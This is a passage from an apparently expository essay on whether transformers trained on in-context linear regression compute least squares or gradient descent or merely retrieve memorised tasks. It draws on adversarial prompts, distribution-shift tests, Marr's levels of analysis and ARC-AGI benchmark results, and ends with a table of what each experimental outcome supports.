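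Liu and colleagues looked for the difference using 20 examples in 5 dimensions. They changed the size of the true weights but kept the input distribution the same. Gradient descent should cope equally well with weights of any size, but their 12-layer transformer did not. They had also trained a network of multiplications and convolutions for high precision. Applied repeatedly, this network had an error 10,000 times lower than the transformer's on the unfamiliar targets. Learned networks can therefore acquire a much more general procedure than this transformer did.

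*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) addresses the same question using prompts whose inputs an attacker has altered to force a chosen wrong prediction. If a transformer computed least squares everywhere, a prompt built to mislead one would mislead the other in the same way. Attacks built against least squares produced similar predictions in some classes of transformer but not all. Attacks built against transformers produced predictions far from those of least squares, and the gap widened as the chosen wrong answer moved further outside the training distribution. Because an attacker searches for prompts that force errors, these results prove that the two functions differ, but not that they differ often.

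The evidence from shallow networks points the other way. von Oswald and colleagues tested their trained models with larger and smaller inputs and weights, and with inputs from normal, exponential and Laplace distributions that the models had never seen. The models' losses stayed close to those of gradient descent or GD++, although the agreement weakened for deeper models. The losses stayed close even in ranges where gradient descent did badly with its tuned learning rate. Failing on the same prompts is often better evidence of a shared method than succeeding on them, since every sound method succeeds on easy prompts. But the simple architecture of these networks left few other methods they could have used, so the result cannot be carried over to a 12-layer softmax transformer.

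Even a map that works only on a limited range of prompts has to work out something new for each one. In 20 dimensions, XᵀX has 210 distinct entries, and matching least squares requires correcting for their particular values. A lookup table that allowed only two values per entry would need about 10⁶³ rows. Producing the right correction for new data is computation by any ordinary standard, however the network acquired the ability.

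A skill can have a limited range and still involve computation. Someone who can multiply two-digit numbers in their head may fail with six-digit numbers, and we don't conclude that they had memorised all 8,100 two-digit products. But six-digit multiplication takes more steps and more memory, whereas tripling every label in a prompt adds no steps to a regression. A person who understood the problem could divide the labels by three, make the prediction and multiply it by three, so the transformer's particular failures still suggest that it lacks the general method.

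### What the model computes and how

Some of this disagreement comes from treating two questions as one. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020) describes a way to separate them, which David Marr proposed in 1982 and which is popular in cognitive science and neuroscience. Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe a system that processes information. For the regression models, they are:

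- **Computational level:** what problem the system solves and what the ideal solution is. Here the problem is to predict a label with the lowest expected squared error. For Gaussian tasks and noise, the solution is ridge regression with λ = σ²/τ².
- **Algorithmic level:** which representations and steps produce the answer. Gradient descent, Newton's method and updates of a stored inverse are candidates.
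- **Implementation level:** how the system physically carries out those steps, or how its software does. In a transformer, this includes which heads and layers do the work.

*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* explicitly places its comparisons of predictions at the computational level. It treats how the model arrives at those predictions as an algorithmic question, which it investigates with probes.

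A lookup account is a claim about the network's algorithm, and predictions alone can refute it only if that algorithm could not produce them. An average of the labels with non-negative weights cannot produce the predictions of least squares, so we can reject it without examining the network. Many other algorithms can produce those predictions, so the predictions don't show which one the network uses.

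Four different methods give almost the same prediction for the worked prompt. One inverts XᵀX, obtains the weights (2, −1) and predicts −1. Another solves for the coefficients (3, −1) and predicts −1 without forming a weight vector. Gradient descent predicts −0.998 after 32 steps, without computing an inverse. A table with an entry for this prompt would also return −1. The table is ruled out only because there are too many possible prompts, and the prediction does not show which of the other three methods produced it.

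Matching predictions do not determine the intermediate quantities, the order of the steps or the behaviour on untested prompts. Hagiwara, for example, drew the queries from the same distribution as the training inputs, so networks that matched on those queries may contain different solvers and might disagree on other queries.

### From regression models to language models

Garg and colleagues began by asking whether language models learn new tasks or are "simply indexing into a vast set of known tasks". Their experiments show that a transformer of GPT-2's design can learn to compute near-optimal regression for new tasks. A single such model refutes the general claim that transformers trained to predict the next item can only retrieve.

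This doesn't show that any particular language model computes regression this way, even though the architecture is shared. Training on 32 million random tasks penalises lookup heavily because the right answer almost never resembles a stored one. Retrieval may work much more often on ordinary text, so training on it may put less pressure on a model to learn a computation.

The argument from error bounds is also harder to apply to a language model. The label-range bound still works, since it depends only on the examples in the prompt, but a bound on recall requires knowing the training data, which outsiders usually don't. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) recommends starting from the training objective because we understand it well, but for a language model we can't tell from the objective alone what the ideal prediction for a column of numbers is.

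Tests on unfamiliar puzzles provide a different kind of evidence. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet argued that models which only "memorize, fetch, apply" programs cannot adapt to novelty. He cited GPT-4o's 5% score on ARC-AGI-1, puzzles designed to test such adaptation. OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on them, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained that version of o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, so familiarity with the format may have helped. Chollet still accepted the result as real adaptation to new tasks and restricted his account to models that answer without searching. He thought o3 searched through written chains of reasoning, but called this speculation.

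*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports scores of 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 for agents built on an open model. The ARC-AGI-3 agents had to discover each game's rules by testing hypotheses, with no training on the test games. The claim that systems built on language models fail on new tasks is therefore out of date. But these systems keep notes and work through many separate passes, so their scores are not evidence that a single pass through the layers carries out regression.

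### What each outcome supports

The same inferences apply to small regression models and language models, provided that the tests use new tasks and the baselines disagree on them.

| Outcome | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions match a neighbour rule or kernel smoother, and not regression | The model's output is an average of the labels of similar examples | How the model measures similarity, and whether it does the same on other kinds of task |
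| Predictions match ridge regression on the training distribution | The model computes a near-optimal estimate there; recall of single tasks and label averaging are ruled out where their error bounds apply | Which solver it uses, and how far its accuracy extends |
| Predictions match in distribution but fail under shift | The model has learned a computation with a limited range, not an exact general solver | Whether the limit comes from the training data, the architecture or a step size fixed in training |
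| Predictions also match under shift | The model has a more general procedure, at least over the range tested | Which of the solvers that agree over that range it uses |
| A probe finds an algorithm's intermediate quantities | The network encodes information that the algorithm would need | Whether the network uses that information, and whether other algorithms need it too |
| Changing those quantities alters predictions as the algorithm implies | This network uses that algorithm, or one very similar to it | Whether another network, or another training run, uses the same one |
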